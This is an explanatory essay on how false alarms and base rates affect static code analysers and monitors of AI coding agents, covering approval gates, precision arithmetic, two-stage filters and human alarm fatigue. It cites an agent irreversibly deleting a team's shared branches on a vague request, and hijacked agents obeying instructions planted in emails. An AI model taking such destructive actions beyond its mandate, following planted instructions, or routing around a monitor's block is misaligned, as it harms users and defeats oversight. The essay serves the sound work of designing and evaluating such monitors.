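# False alarms and base rates: what static code analysis teaches about monitoring AI agents

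## Code warnings, agent monitors and the terms used to measure them

Static code analysis automatically examines a program's source code for possible defects without running the program. Security teams use one branch of it, static application security testing (SAST), to look for flaws that an attacker could exploit. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running shell commands, deleting files and uploading data. An agent monitor is a program, usually a second language model, that judges what the agent does. Static analysis tools and agent monitors both produce alerts, which are reports that a piece of code or an action may be unsafe, and both raise many alerts about harmless code or actions.

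Guo, Tan and colleagues' survey of 130 papers, *Mitigating False Positive Static Analysis Warnings*, describes developers who lose patience with false warnings and then ignore the tool or stop using it. Google repeatedly found that its developers ignored compiler warnings, so a check in its main compilers now either breaks the build or stays out of the compiler's output. Alert fatigue is the usual term for this decline in attention to alerts among people who receive many that need no action.

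It is unclear whether those who receive alerts from agent monitors will also learn to ignore them, since the reader is often a user in the middle of a task or even the agent itself. Unsafe actions seem to be rare. OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents in five months, and according to SecurityBrief New Zealand about 1,000 conversations set off an alert of moderate severity, many of them deliberate tests. Other things being equal, the rarer the real problem, the larger the share of alerts that are false, and the more reason a reader has to ignore them.

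### What a static analyser does

Take a web page that looks up a user by name. The program receives the name from the visitor's browser and puts it into a database query. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, a help page for the company's analyser CodeQL, contrasts unsafe and safe ways of doing this, roughly as follows:

```python
name = request.GET["name"]

# unsafe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % name)

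# safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = %s", [name])
```

In the unsafe line, the visitor's text becomes part of the query. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and gets the whole table back. In the safe line, the database library receives the text separately and handles the quoting. An analyser that looks for this flaw traces data from where outsiders can supply it to where it can do damage, and raises an alert when it finds a route with no safeguard.

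Long routes are harder for a tool to judge. Suppose twenty functions lie between the browser and the query, and one of them replaces the visitor's text with a fixed string. The query is still badly written, but nobody can exploit it. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, included many such cases in its benchmark for security tools and counts an alert on any of them as false. To get every case right, a tool would have to work out what any program can do on any input. No algorithm can do that, so the tool has to approximate. It can report every route it cannot rule out, which leads to over-reporting, or only the routes it is sure of, which means missing some flaws. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the analyser that the Chinese technology company Tencent built for its own use, and attributes its many false alarms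 to a deliberate preference for over-reporting.

### What an agent monitor does

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent and includes cases from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same code, some only on the user's machine and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The command itself was valid, but the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Anthropic designed the monitor to block actions like this.

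The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and checks whether the messages authorise the commands. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that a plausible excuse cannot influence the result. The monitor errs because it has to infer from a few words what the user wanted, whereas a static analyser errs because it cannot compute everything that follows from the code it is given.

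A monitor that suspects an action can block it before it runs, ask a person, or let it run and log it for later review. A monitor that allows or blocks actions before they run is called an approval gate. The choice of response determines who has to deal with a false alarm. Anthropic's gate blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way, and the system calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a similar gate for the coding agent Codex. A separate reviewer agent approves or denies each action it reviews, and after a denial Codex must look for a safer path or stop and ask the user. With gates like these, a false alarm often leads to just one retry, and the user may never hear of it.

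Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is the older arrangement, and OpenAI keeps it as the default in Codex. False alarms then use up the person's attention. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and warns of "approval fatigue". The figure is hard to interpret, because if almost all the commands were harmless, a careful reviewer would accept about as many as someone who had stopped reading them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of impatience. It reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had set a rule that lets through every command beginning with the word `python`.

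Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worries that a guard that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day may be less safe than one that sends five, though most people would assume the opposite. Turan used 125 hand-labelled agent actions, most of them hard cases, to simulate a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a fixed number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while the best setting sent 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. No people took part, and the shape of the result follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, so it is little more than a reason to run the experiment on human reviewers.

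Logging interrupts no one, but any harm has already happened by the time someone reads the log. OpenAI's internal monitor worked this way.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 actions, of which ten are unsafe.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are fractions of these counts.

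| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all checked items that are truly unsafe | 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| Recall | share of unsafe items that the monitor flags | 8 / 10 = 80% |
| Miss rate | share of unsafe items that it lets pass | 2 / 10 = 20% |
| False-positive rate | share of safe items that it flags | 12 / 990 = 1.2% |
| Precision | share of alerts that are true | 8 / 20 = 40% |
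| False discovery rate | share of alerts that are false | 12 / 20 = 60% |

The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Here it is 66, so an alert multiplies the odds that an item is unsafe by 66. The odds are 10 to 990 before the alert and 8 to 12 after it.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless when unsafe items are rare. The monitor in the table gets 986 of 1,000 verdicts right, but a monitor that never flagged anything would get 990. The same problem occurs in real data whenever one class dominates. Du and colleagues tested several models at telling Tencent's false alarms from its real bugs. One model labeled every alarm false and reached 76% accuracy, because 76% of the alarms were false.

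### One phrase for two fractions

The false-positive rate divides the twelve false alarms by the 990 safe actions, while the false discovery rate divides them by the 20 alerts. Some people use "false positives" for the first rate and some for the second, so the same monitor can be described as having "1.2% false positives" or "60% false positives".

People who work with static analysis mostly use "false positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, set a ceiling of 10% for checks shown during code review, which they explain as meaning that developers should feel a check points to an actual issue at least 90% of the time. Du and colleagues use the term for the 328 false alarms among Tencent's 433, and put the rate above 90% when they include the alarms they had to discard for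 lack of context. Invicti, which sells tools that test running applications, also divides false positives by findings reviewed in *Why DAST false positive rate is a metric you should be measuring* (2026). By contrast, the false-positive rate of 0.4% that Anthropic gives for its monitor is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks.

The two figures cannot be compared directly. In the example, a monitor that catches eight of the ten unsafe actions would exceed Google's ceiling with a single false alarm among the 990 safe ones, because one false alert in nine is 11%. Yet its false-positive rate would be 0.1%, a quarter of Anthropic's. Converting one measure into the other requires the base rate and the recall, and figures are often published without them.

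The split has a practical reason. Reviewers can go through a list of alerts and mark each one, but nobody can count the safe items in a large body of code, because it is unclear whether an item is a line, a function or a path through the program. An agent's actions are easy to count. So are the test cases in a benchmark, which is why OWASP scores static analysers by the share of safe cases they flag, even though the field usually uses the term differently. Researchers on agent monitors are also inconsistent. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from four pairings of a monitor with a dataset and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms concerned safe runs. They call this a high false-positive rate, but it is a false discovery rate, which can be high even when a monitor blocks very few safe actions.

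Even with the right fraction, the denominator needs checking. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's gate with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 went to the reviewer agent, which denied seven. That is 1% of the actions reviewed or 0.07% of all actions. (Neither is a false-positive rate, since some of the seven may have deserved the denial.)

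Triage means sorting alerts into those worth acting on and those to drop. The alerts are now the items being sorted, so the precision of the tool that raised them becomes the base rate for triage. Of Tencent's 433 alarms, 105 were real, so 24% was both the analyser's precision and the base rate for a language model that sorts its output. The base rate can be far lower. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of work on the teams that watch company networks for attacks, cites one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

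All of these measures also assume that someone can tell which items are unsafe. Google partly avoids this problem by applying its 10% ceiling to "effective false positives", warnings on which the developer takes no positive action, whether or not they are correct. The tool is therefore penalised for a correct warning that the developer does not understand, but not for a mistaken one that leads to tidier code. OWASP's benchmark treated one kind of attack through browser cookies as impossible, but several tool vendors disagreed, and the project removed the cases in 2015. Labels for agent actions may be even less reliable. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one called 45 safe, which raised the share needing approval or a block from 30% to 64%. The reviewers were simulated and the cases were mostly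 hard, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but a base rate can evidently depend on who does the labelling.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the experience with code warnings applies to agent monitors. Probability theory gives the share of alerts that will be true at a given base rate, but not how people will respond to the false ones. Laboratory experiments can measure that response because the experimenter controls how often the alarm is wrong, though the task is usually artificial, with little at stake. Company deployments and interviews cover real work, but many things change at once in a deployment, and people in interviews are explaining their own behaviour. Tests in which a language model reads the alerts are relevant because a blocked agent is also a language model reading an alert. Records from monitors in daily use show real traffic, but mostly as reported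 by the companies that built the monitors. Benchmarks allow a fair comparison between monitors, but their builders choose the share of unsafe cases.

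## How the base rate decides what an alert is worth

In Anthropic's own tests, its approval gate caught 83% of unsafe actions and blocked 0.4% of safe ones. Suppose a monitor with those rates checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe. It flags 83 of the unsafe actions and about 400 of the safe ones, so only 17% of its alerts are true. If 1,000 of the actions were unsafe, the same monitor would flag 830 of them and 396 safe ones, and 68% of its alerts would be true.

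### Bayes' rule and the odds form

The calculation needs three numbers: the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*. The share of all actions that are both unsafe and flagged is *b* × *r*. The share that are safe and flagged is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

```
precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

This is a case of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alert given an unsafe action into the probability of an unsafe action given an alert. For the monitor above, it gives these results:

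| Base rate | True alerts per 100,000 actions | False alerts per 100,000 actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The number of false alerts barely changes, because nearly all actions are safe in every row. The number of true alerts falls tenfold from each row to the next, so precision falls too.

The same rule is often easier to use with odds:

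```
odds after an alert = odds before the alert × (r / f)
```

The factor *r* / *f* is the likelihood ratio, here 0.83 / 0.004, or 207.5. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 4.8, which is the 17% in the table. The odds form also makes it easy to find the base rate at which half of the alerts are true, about 1 in 209. A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 8,991 when the odds start at 1 to 999. With recall still at 83%, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.83 / 8,991, or about 0.009%, which is one forty-third of the present rate.

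Better recall would not raise precision much. If 1 in 1,000 actions is unsafe, a monitor that caught every unsafe action but still flagged 0.4% of safe ones would have a precision of 20%. Halving the false-positive rate and leaving recall unchanged would bring precision to 29%. A low base rate also means that the absence of an alert adds little information. An action that this monitor lets pass has about a 1 in 5,900 chance of being unsafe, but the chance was only 1 in 1,000 before the check.

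### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, applied this arithmetic to intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for attacks. He published the analysis in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and expanded it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

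His imagined site has a few dozen users and produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day, so the base rate of intrusions is 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught both intrusions and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 would produce two true alarms and one false alarm a day, a precision of 66%. With the same false alarm rate but a recall of 70%, its precision would be 58%.

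If the detector raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day. A security officer might in principle get through that many, but at most two alarms in 102 would be real, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that such systems are limited more by how well they suppress false alarms than by how well they recognise attacks, and that a useful detector for his site would need a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000. Several detectors with published test results had rates ten to a thousand times too high, though the best came close to his requirement.

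The arithmetic is sound, but its result depends on the base rate, and Axelsson called his own figures subjective. His argument also depends on the claim that an officer would stop responding once half or more of the alarms were false. He based this on research about operators of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had tested it in computer security.

Later experience supports the statistical half of the argument. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model that looks for malicious shell commands, much as an agent monitor does. When the researchers ran it on live commands from many clients, it raised far more false alarms than they expected, which they attributed to the base rate. They also warned that tuning the model to reduce false alarms would risk missing more attacks.

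Some replies to Axelsson accept his numbers but question what a designer should do with them. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that precision reaches its maximum as false alarms go to zero, even if detection also goes to zero. A detector that raises one correct alarm a year and no others has perfect precision but may have missed every other intrusion. They recommend plotting precision against recall so that a buyer can see the tradeoff. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the operator's dilemma that responding to every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that use waiting times as a compromise.

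### Test results that leave the base rate out

Researchers often test monitors on data in which unsafe cases are common, which makes precision look much better than it would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for a detector of failed agent runs, on test data in which 144 of 165 runs had failed. At one setting, the detector catches 63.2% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs, a likelihood ratio of about 6. Its precision at that setting would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

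Another common practice is to report a score that does not depend on the base rate, usually AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, can be misleading. On artificial data with a class ratio of 1 to 100, a detector's curve looks excellent even though its precision is too low for many security uses.

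Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the effect for agent monitors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. A hijacked agent is one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. With the same error rates and one attack in 1,000 sessions, its precision would be 0.4%.

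Bayes' rule gives the precision at a new base rate only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and they may not. The false-positive rate is an average over safe cases, so it rises when more of them are hard to recognise as safe. Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. Precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A team whose agents routinely delete branches and handle credentials can therefore expect more false alarms than a test on ordinary coding work would suggest, even at the same base rate.

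*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict misconduct, reports both the miss rate and precision at a stated base rate. This remedy is easy to apply because it needs no new data.

### Why a second stage helps

Anthropic's gate gets its low false-positive rate by checking in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only when it flags an action does a second stage look at the same material again and reason about it. The filter alone catches 93.4% of unsafe actions but flags 8.5% of safe ones. Here is what happens to 100,000 actions at a base rate of 0.1%:

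| | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the filter | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% |
| Blocked after the second stage | 83 | 400 | 17% |

With a precision of 1.1%, the filter would be a terrible gate on its own, but unsafe actions are eleven times as common in the set it passes to the second stage as in the original mixture. The second stage keeps 89% of the unsafe actions in that set and 4.7% of the safe ones, which multiplies the odds that an action is unsafe by about 19 and raises precision to 17%. With the same false-positive rate, the second stage could not have reached that precision on the original mixture.

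This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. Suppose each stage alone catches 90% of unsafe actions and flags 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, both will flag 81% of unsafe actions and only 0.25% of safe ones (5% of 5%), so the likelihood ratio rises from 18 to 324. If they make exactly the same errors, the second stage confirms everything the first flags, and the likelihood ratio stays at 18. Most real pairs fall in between. Anthropic's stages read identical input apart from the final instruction, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. The published rates for the whole gate already include that overlap, but someone who added a third stage of the same kind could not simply multiply its rates by the gate's.

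The second stage also lowers recall somewhat, since it can only remove alerts. In the example it clears 8,092 safe actions and about ten unsafe ones, so those ten go ahead. Roughly 0.13% of the actions it clears are unsafe, hardly more than the 0.1% among all actions. Clearing an action therefore almost cancels the evidence from the filter's alert, as a good second check should when most alerts are false.

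A list of actions that need no check can serve as a first stage that takes even less computation. Anthropic's gate allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without running the monitor. If such a list removed 90% of safe actions and no unsafe ones, it would raise a base rate of 0.1% to 1%, for which the worked table gives a precision of 68%. That figure is too high, because the list removes the actions that are easiest to judge, and the false-positive rate on the rest is likely to be higher.

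### From actions to sessions

Even at a rate of 0.4%, false positives add up when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that 200 safe actions all pass is 0.996^200, or 45%, so the chance of at least one false block is 55%. Over 1,000 safe actions, that chance rises to 98%. Keeping it below 2% for 200 actions would require a false-positive rate of roughly 0.009%, the same rate needed for 90% precision above.

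The monitor's errors are probably not independent here either. An agent that deploys software issues many similar commands, and a monitor that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. The average is still 0.8 false blocks per 200 safe actions, but the blocks cluster, so more sessions have none and a few have many.

Counting by session changes the other measures too. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions of 200 actions each, and 200 of the 200,000 actions are unsafe. The unsafe actions might each fall in a different session, or they might be grouped ten to a session. In both cases, a session counts as flagged if the monitor flags any action in it.

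| | By action | By session, one unsafe action each | By session, ten unsafe actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.1% | 20% | 2% |
| Recall | 83% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 55% | 55% |
| Precision | 17% | 30% | 4% |

All three columns describe the same monitor, with independent errors. A company could correctly report its false-positive rate as either 0.4% or 55%. Recall improves by session partly because a session with ten unsafe actions gives the monitor ten chances to catch one, and partly because a false alarm on a harmless action also counts as catching the session. That may be good enough for someone reviewing logs afterwards, since the alert brings up the right session, but it isn't good enough for a gate, because the first unsafe action that gets through may do the damage.

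Abbasi and colleagues tested monitors that score whole sessions. One of them, AlignmentCheck, asks a language model at each step whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. Its standard rule flags the session if any step looks wrong, so false alarms accumulate as in the table. Using an open model, AlignmentCheck distinguished attacked sessions from safe ones well, with an AUROC of 0.930, but at an attack rate of 2% the rule would have a precision of only 9.6%.

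False alarms add up across a code change as they do across a session. If an analyser wrongly flags 1% of sound functions, a change that touches 40 of them has a 33% chance of at least one false warning. The false-positive rate is 1% if the team counts functions and 33% if it counts changes.

Axelsson called this difficulty the unit of analysis problem. His requirement of one false alarm in 100,000 applies to events of ten records each. Applied to single records, the same rate would produce ten false alarms a day instead of one. Erbacher (2022) gives a more extreme case in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, where he calculates how many people it would take to investigate every false alarm on a large network. He started from 2.5 terabytes of incoming data a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If a detector wrongly flags 0.37% of the packets and an analyst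 handles twelve alarms an hour, each shift needs almost 37,000 analysts.

Erbacher concludes that false alarms have to fall much further before such tools are viable. But the estimate depends heavily on using packets as the unit, which he partly concedes when he calls session data less problematic. A single connection can contain thousands of packets, and no analyst would open a separate case for each. Strasburg, Basu and Wong (2016) try to avoid this problem in *A Cross-Domain Comparable Measurement Framework to Quantify Intrusion Detection Effectiveness* by measuring whether a detector picks up the signals that an event gives off, whatever unit the detector works in.

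### When an alert is worth raising

Precision leaves out what the errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that an action is unsafe, given everything the monitor knows. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, *V* the cost of checking an alert and *F* the further cost if the alert turns out to be false, such as a delay. If the monitor stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it raises an alert, someone pays *V* in any case, and *F* with probability 1 − *p*. Assuming that the check always catches an unsafe action in time, an alert is worth raising when

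```
p × M > V + (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > (V + F) / (M + F)
```

The principle is standard in machine learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities.

OpenAI applies the same reasoning to automated code review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want the reviewer to make comments that maximise this quantity:

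```
P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm
```

A comment is worth making when the result is positive. This condition gives the threshold above, with *C_saved* in place of *M*. As an invented example, suppose catching a bug would save two hours, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only twenty minutes, the threshold is 75%. If it would save less time than the check takes, the threshold exceeds 100% and even a correct comment is not worth making. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

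OpenAI gave up some recall to make the reviewer more precise, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. When it grades code automatically during training, it prefers to catch as many errors as possible and tolerates over-sensitive checks. A false alarm in training takes up nobody's attention, so *V* and *F* are smaller and the threshold is lower.

The most direct reply to Axelsson is also based on costs. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that nobody should choose a detector by its false alarm rate alone. They took a detector modelled on one from a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, where 43 of 660,000 network sessions in a day were intrusion attempts. At its best setting, the detector catches 72% of intrusions and flags 0.015% of harmless sessions, so about 24% of its alarms are true. They assumed that missing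 an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. The operator should then respond to any alarm with more than a 1 in 501 (0.2%) chance of being true. This detector's alarms are far above that threshold, so they merit a response even though about three in four are false.

With the same costs, a policy with lower precision can be the better choice. Ulvila and Gaffney added a second, independent detector of the same quality. At this base rate, the best policy is to respond when either detector raises an alarm. By their formulas for combined error rates, recall rises to 92%, the false-positive rate doubles and precision drops to about 17%. But the expected cost per session falls by more than two thirds, because catching more intrusions outweighs the extra false alarms. Requiring both detectors to agree would be worthwhile only if intrusions were much rarer, below about 1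 in 400,000 sessions.

### When a false block costs one retry

If a false block leads to only one retry, as Anthropic says, a gate can be worthwhile even with very low precision. With no person checking, *V* is zero and *F* is one retry. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the gate makes about 4.8 false blocks for each true one, so blocking is worthwhile if the average unsafe action would do more harm than 4.8 retries. At 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 48 retries. If each retry takes a minute, the average unsafe action would then have to do more harm than a 48-minute delay. Deleting a team's shared branches or publishing a secret key could easily do more harm than that.

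Cárdenas and colleagues object to cost calculations in general because the costs and the base rate are often unknown and can change while the system is running. This objection is weaker when the harm is irreversible. We can be confident that losing a production database is worse than 48 retries, or even 500, without knowing exactly how much worse.

By the same logic, Anthropic's gate might be too lenient. At a base rate of 0.1%, using the fast filter alone would catch about ten more unsafe actions per 100,000 but add 8,092 false blocks. That is 778 retries for each extra catch, or thirteen hours of machine time at a minute each, which may be worthwhile if the action would permanently destroy data.

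But false blocks become more disruptive as blocks become more frequent. Anthropic's gate allows twenty denials per session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, false blocks alone would use these up after about 5,000 safe actions on average, and at 8.5% after only 235. The filter on its own would therefore bring back the interruptions that the gate is meant to avoid. A block can also be far more disruptive than a retry if the agent has no other way to finish the task, and it prevents no harm if the agent reaches the same harmful result another way. The case for low precision holds only if false blocks cause little disruption and true blocks prevent the harm.

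This reasoning is weaker when a person has to look at every alert. At a precision of 2%, a reviewer reads about 49 alerts to find a true one, which takes about four hours at five minutes each. Under the formula, raising every alert would still be worthwhile if the harm were serious enough. But the formula assumes that the reviewer reads the forty-ninth alert as carefully as the first, and people tend to neglect alarms that are mostly false.

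### Keeping the estimate apart from the costs

To use a threshold, a monitor needs an estimate of *p* that does not depend on how bad each kind of error is. If a false approval becomes more harmful, the threshold should fall and the estimate should stay the same. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether language models keep the estimate separate from the threshold. They asked four models to review 720 code patches, half of which had failed an automated test, and to give both a probability of failure and a decision. In one version of the prompt, both kinds of error were equally bad, so the right threshold was 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, which lowers the threshold to 1/11, or 9.1%.

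The stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, although the patch and the evidence were the same. Part of that is noise, because the models also gave different answers to an identical prompt, but the shift was clearly larger than the noise for three of the four. In a controlled comparison, three of the models gave lower probabilities of failure on average when told that a bad patch was more expensive, so they were not simply becoming more cautious. Mistral's model often repeated the threshold as its own estimate. In one set of 80 cases, it did so 37 times when the prompt contained the number and never when it did not.

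Under the high-cost prompt, the models made worse decisions than a reviewer that rejected every patch. Each test case consisted of one good patch and one bad one, so such a reviewer would incur a cost of 1 per case, while the models' own decisions cost between 1.37 and 3.74. Kudum and colleagues then took the probabilities that the same models had given under equal costs and applied the 9.1% threshold in ordinary code. This reduced the cost to between 1.00 and 1.13, a large improvement but still no better than rejecting every patch.

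They also compared two ways of using a second model's warning. In one, they told the reviewing model how reliable the warning was and had it revise its own estimate. In the other, code multiplied the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 4 for a warning that is right 80% of the time. The calculation gave more accurate probabilities in 11 of 12 comparisons. Designers who want a monitor's output to reflect a base rate or a cost are therefore probably better off doing the arithmetic outside the model. The evidence covers only code review. The prompts also changed the costs and the printed threshold together, so it is unclear which influenced the models.

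Estimating the chance of failure separately from the costs does not make up for weak evidence. The second model flagged 54.5% of the bad patches and 35% of the good ones, so a warning multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.6 and a clean result multiplies them by 0.7. Half the patches were bad, so even after a clean result the chance of failure is 41%, far above the 9.1% threshold, and the reviewer should still not accept the patch. If only 5% were bad, the chance of failure after a warning would be under 8%, and the reviewer should accept the patch anyway. With those costs and no other evidence, the warning could change the right decision only if between about 6% and 12.5% of patches were bad.

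## Laboratory experiments on people who answer alarms

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people give every alarm the same care. The experimenters know which alarms are true, so they can count how many real problems people miss.

### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms like those in an airliner's cockpit. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the share of alarms they could expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other students, about 10%, answered all of the alarms or none.

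Matching rightly leads people to respond less to a less reliable alarm, but it is a poor policy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. To that person, every alarm from the same system is equally likely to be true, so either all of them are worth answering or none are. Suppose 75 of 100 alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. Answering every alarm produces 25 errors. Answering 75 at random produces about 38, and half of those are missed real problems. At a precision of 25%, a person who matches ignores three quarters of the real problems, which is hard to defend if a miss does much more harm than a needless response.

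Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, covered a wider range of precision, from 10% to 90%, by changing how often real problems occurred. They ran four experiments with 256 participants. In the first, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most students adopted one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered. In the second experiment, participants could look at the underlying data, though this took time away from another task, and they neglected far fewer alarms. Making the check more laborious did not undo the improvement, but the amount of other work participants had to do at the same time affected it.

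Axelsson guessed that a security officer would stop responding once half or more of the alarms were false. In these experiments, he was roughly right about where neglect begins when people cannot check the alarms, but the decline is gradual, and it is much smaller when they can check. Manzey and colleagues also cite a 1995 experiment by Getty and others in which people mostly responded at once when precision was 39% or more, and became slow only at 25%. A coding agent's permission prompt shows the command, so the reader can in principle check it on the spot, but is usually busy with something else.

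Driving is a harder test because collisions are rare. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied the base-rate argument to devices that warn drivers of a crash. Its conclusions came from analysis, not an experiment. It found that even a sensitive device with a low false-alarm rate would mostly warn of collisions that were not about to happen, and that drivers would dislike it.

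Later evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) reviews repeated findings that false alarms make people respond less, but also simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with an unreliable warning than with none. It also cites police data showing fewer crashes among cars with forward collision warnings, even though recordings of everyday driving confirm that few such warnings precede a near-collision. In one of the paper's own experiments, 46 drivers watched dashcam clips and located hazards faster after a beep, even when it came a tenth of a second late. Every clip contained a hazard, so the experiment did not test false alarms. Still, the crash data are a counterexample to the idea that people always ignore low-precision alarms. It may help that a driver can respond to the warning by glancing at the road.

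### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's technical report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), which preceded their 2007 journal article, examined which kind of error by an automated aid does more damage. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. A quarter of the students had no aid. The rest had one that alerted them when it detected a failure, and for two of the groups it was wrong in 32 trials.

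| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Precision | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | not applicable | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 0.42 s |
| 32 false alarms, no misses | 72 | 56% | 1.91 s |
| 32 misses, no false alarms | 8 | 100% | 0.88 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took more than twice as long to respond as those with no aid. They still heeded the aid, reporting 93% of the failures it announced. They apparently checked the gauge before answering, but still went along with 35% of the false alarms. They also steered worse while the aid was silent than the group with the perfect aid did, perhaps because they no longer trusted it to announce every failure, although it never missed one. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses.

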